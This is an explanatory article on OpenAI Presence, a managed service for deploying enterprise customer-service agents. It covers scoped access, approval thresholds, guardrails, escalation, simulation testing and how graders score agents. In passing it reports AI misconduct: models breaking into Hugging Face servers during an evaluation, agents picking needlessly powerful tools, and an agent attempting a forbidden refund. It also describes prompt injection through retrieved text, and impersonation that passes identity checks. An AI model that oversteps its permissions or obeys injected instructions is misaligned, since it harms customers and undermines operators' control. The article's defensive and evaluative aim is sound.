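# OpenAI Presence: how OpenAI deploys AI agents inside companies

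## What OpenAI announced in July 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched OpenAI Presence on 22 July 2026. It is a managed product for deploying AI agents that answer a company's customers and employees by voice and chat. The company agrees a project with OpenAI rather than downloading software or opening an account. Engineers from OpenAI or a partner firm then build the agent, connect it to the company's systems and put it into service. Only large organisations that OpenAI accepts can buy Presence.

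OpenAI (2026) wrote in its launch post that each deployment starts with one job, such as supporting insurance claims or handling employees' IT requests. The agent gets "scoped access", meaning only the knowledge and system access that the job requires. The company using the agent decides what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval, and when a person should take over. After launch, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, studies records of real conversations and proposes changes to the agent, which the company's staff can test and approve.

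### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions in other software, such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. Developers usually give the model a list of operations, called tools, with a description of what each one does and what information it needs. When the model's output is a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries out the operation and feeds the result back to the model, which requests another tool or replies to the person. OpenAI's glossary for Codex, written for programmers, similarly defines an agent as a worker that "reasons over context, uses tools, and completes a task", a definition that also fits a customer-service agent.

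An employee who cannot log in to the payroll system might call the IT help desk. A scripted phone menu offers a few options written in advance, then plays a recording or puts the caller in a queue. It cannot help if none of the options match the problem. A question-answering chatbot can take a description in the employee's own words and find the right help article, but the employee still has to follow the instructions, which may end with "contact the help desk". An agent could check the caller's identity, find that the account locked after too many wrong passwords, reset it and close the case. If it found that the security team had frozen the account on purpose, it should stop and pass the conversation to a person, which is called an escalation or handoff.

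An agent's mistakes are also more serious than a chatbot's, because an agent may change a record or give the wrong person access to an account before anyone can check the answer it is working from.

This is part of why companies have found agents easy to demonstrate but hard to run in daily service. A demonstration needs only one conversation to go well, and the presenter picks it, whereas an agent in service has to handle whatever requests come in. Suppose, for illustration, that a request takes five steps and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets all five right about 90% of the time, so a company with 10,000 requests a month would have roughly 1,000 with at least one error. Many of those errors would be harmless, but the company has to find the ones that are not. An agent's correct answers can also become wrong, for example if the leave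 policy changes and nobody updates the agent.

When OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, its platform for managing agents, in February 2026, it described a manufacturer whose agents had cut production-optimisation work from six weeks to one day, and an investment company whose agents had given salespeople over 90% more time with customers. These are a supplier's accounts of unnamed customers, so they show little about how often such projects succeed. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) concluded that managing agents was quickly becoming a major challenge for companies. Six months later, Kobsik's *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses* (2026) still called reliable use in real business settings "a messy problem".

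*OpenAI Presence Pitches 'Trusted' AI Agents to Enterprises* (Fagan, 2026) says companies had been slow to move agents past pilots because the systems are hard to secure and supervise, and can surprise their operators. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches Presence for Enterprise AI Agents* similarly judges such products by whether they can operate safely and consistently inside a complex business with strict controls on customer data and on who may decide what. OpenAI does not really dispute these concerns. Its launch post opens by claiming that companies no longer need proof that agents can work and now need them to be reliable enough for valuable work in production. The claim that agents no longer need proving is convenient for OpenAI as a seller, but all three sources agree that companies need agents to be reliable.

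### The parts of the product

OpenAI names six components:

- Policies and standard operating procedures: the company's rules and step-by-step instructions for the job.
- Guardrails: checks that run alongside the agent and can stop or redirect it when a conversation or action leaves the company's limits.
- Approved actions: the operations the company allows the agent to carry out, alone or after a person signs off.
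- Simulations: rehearsed conversations, run before release, in which the agent faces an invented customer.
- Evaluation tools: among them graders, programs that score whether the agent reached the right outcome and followed policy.
- The Codex improvement process: Codex looks for weak points in the agent's real conversations and suggests updates.

The last of these depends on session logs, the stored records of each conversation and of the actions the agent took in it. On its help page for Presence, OpenAI refers to session records and action histories. It also promises there that a team receiving an escalation will get "structured context" with it. OpenAI does not define the term, but it presumably means something like a summary of what the caller wants and what the agent has already tried.

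Policies are instructions to the model, and guardrails are there for when the model doesn't follow them. OpenAI has not explained how its guardrails work. They might be fixed rules in ordinary code, a second language model that reads the conversation as it happens, or a mixture of the two. A second model can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also misjudge a conversation, just as the first can. Scoped access is a cruder protection but in one respect a firmer one, because a caller cannot talk an agent into using a system it has no connection to.

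OpenAI also describes Presence as a product that gets better with use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI Presence connects AI agents to enterprise data with built-in guardrails* (2026) reports that Codex proposes changes, which staff test and approve before they go live. According to the help page, the controls can include a way to roll back a new version.

OpenAI uses the phrase "can include" for nearly all the controls on that page, such as simulations and guardrails, and which ones a customer gets depends on the deployment. The six components are therefore better read as a list of options than as a guarantee about any particular Presence agent.

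### What the agents are for

OpenAI's product page lists six kinds of work for Presence, three of which involve dealing with customers. In customer support, the agent resolves common requests and leaves complex cases to staff. In what OpenAI calls demand generation, it talks to potential buyers, works out which are serious and records their needs for the sales team. In claims, it collects the required information, applies the claims policy, updates the company's systems and sends riskier cases to specialists.

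The other three agents are entirely or mostly internal. A human resources agent answers questions about leave, benefits, payroll and expenses, and guides new employees through forms and account set-up. An IT help desk agent handles password resets, account access and software problems. A procurement agent takes new suppliers and purchase orders from the first request to approval, and routes exceptions to the right team.

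The launch post lists outbound sales, in which the company approaches potential customers, but the product page mentions inbound prospects, who contact the company themselves. OpenAI has not said whether any customer uses Presence for outbound sales.

All six involve high-volume, repetitive work. OpenAI says Presence suits organisations with large, repeatable workflows that need close oversight, and it calls customer support and voice strong early uses. At launch, the only production deployment it pointed to was its own English-language phone support line, where it says the agent resolves 75% of inbound issues without human help. The three outside companies it named, BBVA in Mexico, SoftBank and the insurer IAG, were testing or exploring customer service uses. OpenAI named no user for human resources, procurement or sales.

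Fagan contrasted this with OpenAI's description of the product as "battle-tested", and the objection is partly fair. OpenAI says Presence grew out of years of deploying agents with customers. That may well be true, but the launch post includes no results from those deployments, so readers cannot judge how demanding they were.

### Who can buy it

OpenAI calls the release "limited general availability", meaning that it considers the product finished enough to sell but sells it only to customers it accepts. In software, general availability normally means that a product has left testing and anyone may buy it. Companies apply through their OpenAI account team, and access depends on whether the job suits the product, whether the company is ready to install it, and whether OpenAI and its partners have staff available to do the work.

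That last condition follows from the way OpenAI delivers Presence. Its forward deployed engineers, who work inside the customer's organisation, lead deployments with a few large systems integrators, outside firms that connect new products to a company's existing software. There is no self-service sign-up. On its help page, OpenAI warns that an agent does not become ready for production "simply by ingesting documents", and that each one needs integration, testing, review and approval before launch. eWeek pointed out that this approach could put off smaller companies that want a tool they can set up quickly themselves.

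The terms do not appear to have changed since. In early September 2026, OpenAI's *Presence for enterprise* page still described a limited programme for eligible enterprises, "not yet available as a self-serve product". No sign of a wider release had appeared by early December.

On 10 November OpenAI opened a test version of Business Agents, a separate product within ChatGPT that eligible online shops and online-service firms in the United States can launch for themselves. In *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*, Constantin (2026) reported that a ChatGPT user who sees a business in an answer can open its profile and chat with its agent, which replies from the company's product details. Businesses can also pay for advertisements that lead to the same agent. The launch did not make Presence self-service.

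### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not said which model Presence runs on. According to the help page, Presence uses OpenAI models in a configuration specific to each workflow, which may combine real-time conversation with deeper reasoning or tool use. Different agents may therefore run on different models, and an agent's model may change as its workflow develops. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Codex, which proposes changes to the agent, ran on GPT-5.6, a family of models OpenAI had released the month before, but this may not be the model that customers talk to.

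The technical documentation is equally thin. Agentpedia, a small guide site, found no architecture diagram, list of regions or API reference in the launch material. An API is the interface that would let a customer's programmers connect their own software to the product. Agentpedia said these gaps are not defects in themselves when the supplier installs the product, but that buyers should ask about them and not assume that Presence works like OpenAI's separate API for developers.

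The news site OODA Loop noted that OpenAI had disclosed no prices, geographic limits, contract terms or engineering cost estimates. OpenAI has also made no public service commitments, such as a minimum uptime or a maximum response time. It settles these separately for each deployment.

OpenAI also leaves data handling to the individual contract, including what the agent can see, what goes into the session logs, how long the customer or OpenAI keeps them, where they are stored and who may read them. This matters beyond the individual customer because OpenAI says that "generalized insights" from every deployment feed its research and improve the product for all customers. It has not said publicly what these insights consist of or how it separates them from the conversations they came from. Customers can ask before signing a contract, but people who call their phone lines have no comparable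 document to consult.

The timing of the launch also drew criticism. Fagan called it awkward to sell agents on the strength of their guardrails one day after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation. The main lesson OpenAI (2026) drew was that "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". The incident happened in a research test, not in a customer's deployment, so it is poor evidence about how well the guardrails in Presence work. But it does give buyers a good reason to ask how they work, a question OpenAI has so far left to private conversations.

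## A billing dispute: what the agent may access and when a person takes over

OpenAI's fullest example of a Presence task is a billing problem, which it describes in one sentence of its launch post. The agent understands the request, verifies the customer, looks up account information, applies company policy and takes an approved action. OpenAI has not published a real conversation of this kind or the settings behind one. To see what each step involves, suppose a company sells a subscription for $49 a month, and a customer calls because her card statement shows two $49 charges for March.

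### From the complaint to the refund

The agent can start without access to the customer's account. To understand the request, it needs only the caller's words and perhaps the company's help articles, and it has no reason to change anything. It can still misunderstand, because "You charged me twice" might mean a duplicate payment, two subscriptions under different email addresses, or a temporary hold that the bank will release automatically, and each has a different remedy.

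On the phone, the agent also has to hear the caller correctly. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice systems on simulated calls to a utility's billing line. The systems met every requirement in 38.7% of calls with no background noise, but in only 8.6% of calls with a television playing. Some agents mistook the television for the caller and answered it. The calls were deliberately difficult, with two to four requests each, so agents would probably do better on ordinary ones.

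Next, the agent has to check that the caller is the account holder. It collects a few details and passes them to a verification tool, which should return only whether they match. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, the caller gives an account number, a full name and one other detail, such as a postal code. If the check fails, the tool returns the number of attempts left but not which detail was wrong, and it locks after three failures. Until the check succeeds, the software blocks every account tool, but the agent can still transfer the call to a person. After that, the tools work only on the verified account, so the agent cannot open another customer's account by entering a different number.

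A strict check can also shut out genuine customers whose details the agent mishears. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) gave voice agents 200 tasks that each required them to record a detail exactly, such as a name, address or identifier. Four voice set-ups did this reliably in only 14% to 41% of tasks, while a comparable text agent passed them all. A fixed routine of spelling, reading back, correcting and confirming raised the rate by 14 to 31 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. Results can be better in whole conversations. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 got callers through authentication in 93% of simulated conversations without added disturbances.

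Once the caller has passed the identity check, the agent looks up the account. It needs to read recent charges, the subscription's status and any earlier refunds, but it doesn't need to change anything yet. The main risk to the refund is that the agent misreads the account, for example by treating a pending charge as completed. Read access also creates a disclosure risk, because a model can repeat whatever it has read. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refund agent that checked a customer's email and billing address and found, in the same record, an internal risk rating, a watchlist flag and staff notes that it was not allowed to disclose. A safer lookup tool would withhold the rating, flag and notes and return only a notice that the case needs a specialist.

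The agent then compares the facts with the company's policy, which again only involves reading. In a sample procedure from *trajectory-judge* (2026), an online retailer's refund agent must read the item's refund policy, confirm eligibility before moving any money and refund exactly the authorised amount. If the customer is not eligible, it must escalate. An agent can still apply an outdated policy or skip a step when the caller pushes. An earlier test of credit-card support, *VAmoS Bench* (2026), required agents to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, the agents succeeded in only 1 of 33 calls, even though the conversations stayed fluent.

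The refund is the only step that changes anything outside the conversation. The agent might refund the wrong charge or the wrong amount, or tell the customer that the money is on its way when the refund has failed. In the utility test, agents followed the verification rule in 99.0% of calls but made the required account changes correctly in only 54.8%. Simulated callers considered their goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those calls had failed. A company therefore has to check the agent's actions against its billing records rather than rely on whether callers are satisfied.

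The test included OpenAI's own models, and GPT-Live 1 completed 39.2% of the calls, close to the best result of 44.7%. However, Meyer and colleagues built the connections themselves and tried one configuration per supplier, while a Presence customer gets engineers who adapt the agent to one job. So the results are better evidence of where billing agents fail than of how often a Presence agent would fail.

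### Scoped access as least privilege

Security engineers know scoped access as the principle of least privilege. NIST's *least privilege*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the definition: a system should restrict users, and programs acting for them, to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". For an agent, this covers which records it can read, which operations it can request and what it can fill in when it requests one. The invented company could give its billing agent broad tools or narrow ones:

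| Purpose | Broad tool | Narrow tool |
|---|---|---|
| Check charges | Search the whole customer database | Show the last 90 days of charges on the verified account |
| Return money | Send any amount to any card | Refund one listed charge to the card that paid it |
| Record the outcome | Edit any field in the customer's record | Add a note to the billing case |

If the agent picks the wrong charge with the narrow refund tool, the company loses $49. With the broad tool, the agent could misplace a decimal point and send $4,900, or a dishonest caller could persuade it to send the money to a different card.

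The company could instead give the agent both sets of tools and instruct it to prefer the narrow ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make that choice by themselves. The researchers gave eleven models 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. Six models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, mostly after temporary faults such as connection errors. It used a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Instructions to use the least powerful tool had limited effect once tools began to fail.

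Faults such as timeouts are routine in billing systems. If the refund tool times out, an agent that can also edit account balances might credit the customer's account instead. The customer would then receive the money twice if the original refund had gone through. An agent that couldn't edit balances could only retry the refund or pass the case to a person.

Narrow tools also make the agent less useful. If the duplicate charge is 91 days old, the agent in this example cannot access it and has to pass an easy case to an employee. The company can check its logs to see how often this happens and then widen the window, but it may not learn that access was too broad until something has gone wrong.

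### What the agent may do alone

After the company chooses the agent's tools, it decides how freely the agent may use them. OpenAI leaves that choice to each customer and has published no standard thresholds, so the thresholds below are invented.

| Case | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A verified customer was charged $49 twice for one subscription | The agent | It refunds one charge at once to the original card |
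| A customer says she cancelled months ago and wants $300 back | An employee approves or rejects | The agent prepares the refund and waits |
| The caller passes verification, but the account shows signs of fraud | An employee takes over | The agent stops and hands over the conversation |

Approval is a smaller interruption than a takeover. An employee who approves the $300 refund makes one decision, and the agent keeps talking to the customer. In the fraud case, the employee takes over the conversation because they may have to ask new questions and judge how much to reveal.

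OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for teams that build their own, suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool only reads data or also changes it, whether the company can undo the action, what permissions the tool needs and how much money is involved. The guide recommends human oversight for high-risk actions, including large refunds, until the company is confident in the agent.

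*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a formula for when an agent should ask a person. If *p* is the probability that the agent is right, *r* the cost of a human review and *e* the cost of an error, then acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *e*, and asking a person costs *r*. The agent should therefore ask whenever *p* is below 1 − *r*/*e*. If a review takes $6 of staff time and a mistaken refund costs its full amount, the agent should be at least 88% sure before refunding $49 without asking, and 98% sure before refunding $300.

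The formula works only if the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate, which it often isn't. The same paper tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals. Most of the models overestimated their own accuracy, and their willingness to escalate varied widely even within one family. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once its chance of being right exceeded about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano tended to do so only above about 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini the cost of an error and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. These models are small by current standards, but a company can't know how a new model will behave without testing it. A dollar limit is cruder than a probability, but the company can check that the software follows it.

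Besides a limit on each refund, the company would need a limit per customer and a daily limit on the agent's total refunds. Otherwise, if the agent may refund $49 without asking, a persistent caller could try for the same amount every week.

### Guardrails and approvals in OpenAI's developer tools

OpenAI has not explained how Presence enforces such limits. The closest public evidence is the documentation for its Agents SDK, a software kit that programmers use to build their own agents. Presence may work differently, but the kit shows what OpenAI considers good practice.

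According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a programmer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it and returns the pending request with a saved copy of the agent's state. Once someone approves or rejects the request, the agent resumes where it stopped. The saved state can be stored, so the employee doesn't have to answer while the customer is on the line. OpenAI's *人机协作*, a Chinese-language guide to the same feature, explains that the programmer can supply a function that decides whether each request needs approval, so one refund tool could pay $49 at once and pause at $300.

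The kit's input guardrails check the user's message, its output guardrails check the final answer, and its tool guardrails check individual tool calls before or after they run. By default, input guardrails run at the same time as the agent, which keeps replies fast, but OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used a tool by the time a guardrail flags the message. In the billing case, the company could detect a fraudulent request just after paying it. Programmers can make the agent wait for the check, which slows the reply.

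OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that performs the action. Before each refund, a tool guardrail could confirm that the charge belongs to the verified account, that the amount matches and that nobody has already refunded the charge. It could then allow the call, reject it with a message to the agent, or stop the run.

Fixed checks of this sort can work better than instructions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks every proposed tool call against written rules, such as "authenticate before accessing data", and makes the model try again if the call breaks one. In one retail test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund although its instructions forbade it, but with Agent-C the agent refused and escalated the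 request. Across the retail and airline tests, GPT-5 followed the rules in 83.7% of cases without Agent-C and in all of them with it. The share of tasks it completed within the rules rose only from 66.1% to 70.6%, so with Agent-C it still failed almost 30% of tasks, even though it broke no rules.

### Errors inside the limits

The agent can follow every rule and still issue a wrong refund. If it mistakes two legitimate subscriptions for a duplicate charge, it will refund a valid charge on the verified account, for the right amount, to the right card. One such error costs $49, but if a badly worded policy is the cause, the agent may repeat it on a thousand calls before anyone notices. Narrow access limits the loss on each call but not the total, so the daily cap and regular checks of completed refunds are better protection here.

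Impersonation gets around the limits differently, because every later step relies on the verification result. In the utility test, an account number, a name and the amount of the last bill were enough to pass, and anyone holding a paper bill is likely to have all three. The 99.0% figure measures whether agents followed the check, not whether the check could tell a customer from an impostor. The narrow refund tool removes much of the reward, since refunds go to the real customer's card. The impostor could still learn about the account, and would gain more if the agent could change the email address or the card on file, so those changes need stronger proof of identity than a refund does. OpenAI says only that it settles authentication separately for each Presence deployment.

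Outsiders can also try to influence the agent by putting instructions in the text it retrieves, which engineers call prompt injection. A model receives both its instructions and the customer's file as text, so it may follow a sentence in an uploaded receipt or an old message as if it were an instruction. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), restricting an agent to the tools its task seemed to need removed about 93% of successful attacks in replays of an older agent's runs. However, at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that the restriction left out. With the narrow refund tool, hidden text might still trigger an undeserved $49 refund, but it could not send the money to a new card.

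### Handing over to a person

OpenAI's help page lists three grounds for escalation: a policy, a risk or a workflow that requires human judgment. In the billing case, a policy might allow only staff to issue refunds on closed accounts. A recent change of address followed by several refund requests would be a risk. The workflow would require human judgment if the customer says she cancelled by phone but the company has no record of the call, since no rule can settle whom to believe. OpenAI's guide to building agents adds a limit on failed attempts, so that an agent that repeatedly fails to understand the caller hands the call to a person.

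Fixed rules, rather than the model, can make the final decision to escalate. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which the model can propose a handoff, but rules determine whether it happens, based on a running record of clarifications and earlier requests for a person. Such rules are easier to test than a model's judgment, though a company could write them so strictly that callers cannot reach a person. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), more than 90% of the triage agent's handoffs were necessary, and it made more than 90% of the handoffs that were needed. At that level, up to one in ten customers who needed a person might still not get one.

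The "structured context" that OpenAI promises the receiving team could follow a published proposal, the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), which would have a handoff between shifts include a summary of the task, its current status, the next action, anything blocking it and the policies in force. For the disputed $300, a useful record would contain:

- the customer's request, in one or two sentences;
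- how the agent verified the caller, and any failed attempts;
- the charges in dispute, copied from the billing system;
- what the agent has already done, tried or promised;
- the policy that applies and the reason for escalating;
- the decision the employee now has to make.

The record should keep data from the billing system separate from the agent's own summary. If the agent misunderstood the complaint, its summary will probably repeat the mistake and mislead an employee who relies on it.

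The best evidence on whether people can rescue these conversations comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an August 2024 experiment on its Taobao marketplace, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 text chats. Alibaba randomly assigned workers either to handle every chat themselves or to supervise an AI agent on certain standard issues and handle the rest themselves. On the standard issues, chats became about a sixth shorter and customers were about as likely to contact the company again, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The supervising workers earned slightly better ratings on the chats they handled in full, apparently because they could give them more attention.

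The researchers then compared 11,069 chats that the agent had handled with similar chats handled entirely by people:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Repeat contact within seven days | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
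| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Workers could repair a technical failure, though the chat took longer. They did much worse when the alarm came after the customer had lost patience, usually late in the conversation. In those chats they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of recovery and made less effort.

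This comparison is weaker than the experiment because customer frustration was not randomly assigned. The matched chats had similar issues, customers and workers, but the researchers could not identify which customers would have lost their temper with an AI agent. Some of the gap may therefore reflect more difficult customers rather than late handovers. The agent also dates from 2024 and worked only in text.

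Even so, the results support escalating to a person before the customer gets angry. The invented company could escalate after two failed attempts to find the duplicate charge, even if the customer shows no frustration. That would send more calls to its staff, so a company that judges its agent mainly by how few calls reach a person has a reason to escalate too late.

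## A changed refund policy: testing the agent and updating it from session logs

A company that uses a billing agent will eventually change the rules the agent applies. OpenAI's launch post includes a screenshot of simulation results for one such change, a new annual refund policy. The post does not discuss the policy, so the details below are invented.

Suppose the subscription company from the billing dispute also sells a cheaper plan for $120 a year. Until now it has refunded annual plans only in the first 14 days. It now adopts these rules:

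- A customer who cancels within 30 days gets the full $120 back.
- A customer who cancels later gets $10 for each full month left on the plan.
- Plans bought before 1 October stay under the old 14-day rule.
- An employee decides the case if the customer has already had a refund in the past year.

### Writing the policy

An agent can misapply even these short rules. Someone who cancels five months and a week after buying has six full months left, so the company owes $60. An agent that subtracts five from twelve would refund $70. The company can avoid this error by having its billing software calculate the amount, but then it has to change the refund tool as well as the policy, because the tool in the billing case could only refund a whole charge.

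The company also has to find every older document that contradicts the new rules, such as a help article that says annual plans are non-refundable after two weeks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on support tasks at an invented bank whose products and rules filled 698 documents. A typical task drew on about 19 of them. Even when given exactly the documents it needed, the best model completed only 39.7% of tasks. In one task, the customer wanted to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit, but the bank rejected any increase while a dispute was open. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them, so the increase was rejected. An agent given a correct refund policy may therefore still fail to combine it correctly with the company's other rules.

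### Rehearsing with invented customers

OpenAI says that teams can test an agent on common requests, edge cases and higher-risk scenarios before it reaches users. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026), Presence can generate the edge cases itself. For the refund policy, a first set might look like this:

| Kind of request | Invented customer | Correct result |
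|---|---|---|
| Common | Cancels 12 days after buying | $120 refund |
| Common | Asks what she would get back, but has not decided | The amount, and no refund |
| Rare | Cancels five months and a week after buying | $60 refund |
| Rare | Bought on 30 September, cancels on 20 October | No refund, with an explanation |
| Risky | Had a refund in March, insists that a manager has approved another | Handover to an employee |

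OpenAI has not explained how Presence runs these rehearsals. The best-known public method comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the first of a family of customer-service tests from Sierra, which sells such agents and competes with OpenAI. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has a written policy and tools connected to a test database. The instructions allow only one correct final state of the database, so software can check the result however the conversation went. The refund company could run the same kind of test on a copy of its billing records without moving any money.

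A simulated customer can follow its instructions and still behave unlike a real one. Shi and colleagues reviewed 194 of their simulated bank conversations and found only 4 in which the customer made an error serious enough to spoil the task. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between simulated customers and people. In that study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, always with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

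The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by being polite, volunteering order numbers and rarely pushing back when it made a mistake. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told one model how real customers differ from simulated ones. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

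The gap also depends on who the real customers are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulations missed the real success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

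Simulations were sometimes too pessimistic. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. Some of this gap is expected because tasks chosen for five straight failures tend to go better on any further attempt. The study also had only three tasks at each level of difficulty, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The choice of simulator also affected the results. On the full retail test, the same agent scored 67.0% with one Claude model as the customer and 75.9% with a newer one.

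*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) found a similar pattern with simulated shoppers who used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They resembled real shoppers in how often they completed tasks, what they bought and how long they talked, but captured less of people's feelings and criticism.

So simulations can find failures cheaply, but they are poor at predicting how often real customers will meet them. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The refund company could ask employees and a few customers with different accents and levels of patience to act out its five scenarios by phone.

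### What the graders check

OpenAI says simulations and graders check whether the agent in a rehearsed conversation reached the right outcome, followed policy, used its tools correctly and escalated when appropriate.

A run can pass one check and fail another. If a customer cancels on day 12 and receives $120, the outcome is right. But the agent broke the policy if it didn't check for an earlier refund, even if there wasn't one. It used its tools badly if it requested the refund twice and only the billing system's check stopped the second payment. And if it passed this simple case to an employee who then paid, it escalated unnecessarily. Escalation is the correct outcome in the last row of the table, so a grader that penalised every handoff would penalise the agent for handling that case correctly.

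Some of these checks need only ordinary code. OpenAI's developer guide *Working with evals* includes an example grader that compares the category a model gives an IT request with the label a person gave it, and passes only an exact match. OpenAI scheduled the guide's platform to close on 30 November 2026, so the example illustrates a method but may not resemble what Presence uses. An exact match would work well for checking the refund amount. It takes judgment to decide whether the agent clearly explained the old rule to the customer who bought on 30 September, and a company that wants to make that judgment thousands of times will probably use another language model.

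An exact check is only as reliable as its answer key. Yano, Hirako and colleagues translated the τ-bench tests into Japanese for *J-tau* (2026) and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent could pass only by guessing the card in the answer key. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test have known faults.

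Yano and colleagues also found that the scoring software retried empty or garbled replies and left a run out of the average if the retries also failed. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the English airline tasks with those runs left out and 28.7% when the researchers counted them as failures. A company that left crashed or silent calls out of its own results would overstate its agent's success rate in the same way.

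Graders that are language models can make a different kind of mistake, flagging a real error but explaining it wrongly. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had three experienced data scientists review the errors that such graders had flagged in 225 agent runs, 185 of them from τ-bench's retail tasks. For the best grader, the reviewers agreed that there was an error at the flagged point about 88% of the time, but they agreed with both the flag and its explanation only about 65% of the time. A team that relied on these explanations to fix an agent would often fix the wrong thing.

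The reviewers looked only at runs that a grader had flagged, so the study does not measure how many errors the graders missed. Missed errors are the greater danger for a refund policy, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of someone's time. The company could estimate the miss rate by planting known mistakes, such as a $70 refund where $60 is due, and counting how many the grader catches.

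People's judgments of success can also differ from automatic scores. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check had succeeded, and that 33% of those that passed had failed or only partly succeeded. Participants could not see the database, and some answer keys were wrong, so neither the participants' judgments nor the database check is always right. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations slightly lower than people did on whether the agent had completed the task, but much higher on how human it seemed. As in the billing dispute, the refund company should use its billing records to check payments and ask customers only about the service.

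### Why one successful run is weak evidence

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that handles a refund request correctly once may get it wrong the next time. An agent that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in the test. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* on every attempt, pass^k is *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

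In practice, the tester runs each task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over tasks

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If the agent passes 8 of 10 runs of the 30-day refund task, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only successes. Its pass^4 on that task is therefore 33%, although its average success rate is 80%. To be 95% sure that an agent fails a scenario less than 5% of the time, the company would need 59 runs without a failure.

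In the 2024 results, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been only 2% if it had a 61% chance on every task, so it must have handled some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The refund company should therefore look at each scenario separately, because an average can hide these differences. An agent that always succeeds in nine scenarios and always fails in the tenth also averages 90%, but the company can send the tenth kind of request to its staff and let the agent handle the rest.

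Scores have risen a great deal since then. Yano and colleagues reported these averages over three attempts in October 2026, with faulty replies counted as failures:

| Kind of support | GPT-5.6 Sol, English | GPT-5.6 Sol, Japanese | Claude Fable 5, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 87.3% | 84.7% | 90.7% |
| Retail | 81.3% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| Telecom | 85.1% | 90.9% | 99.4% |

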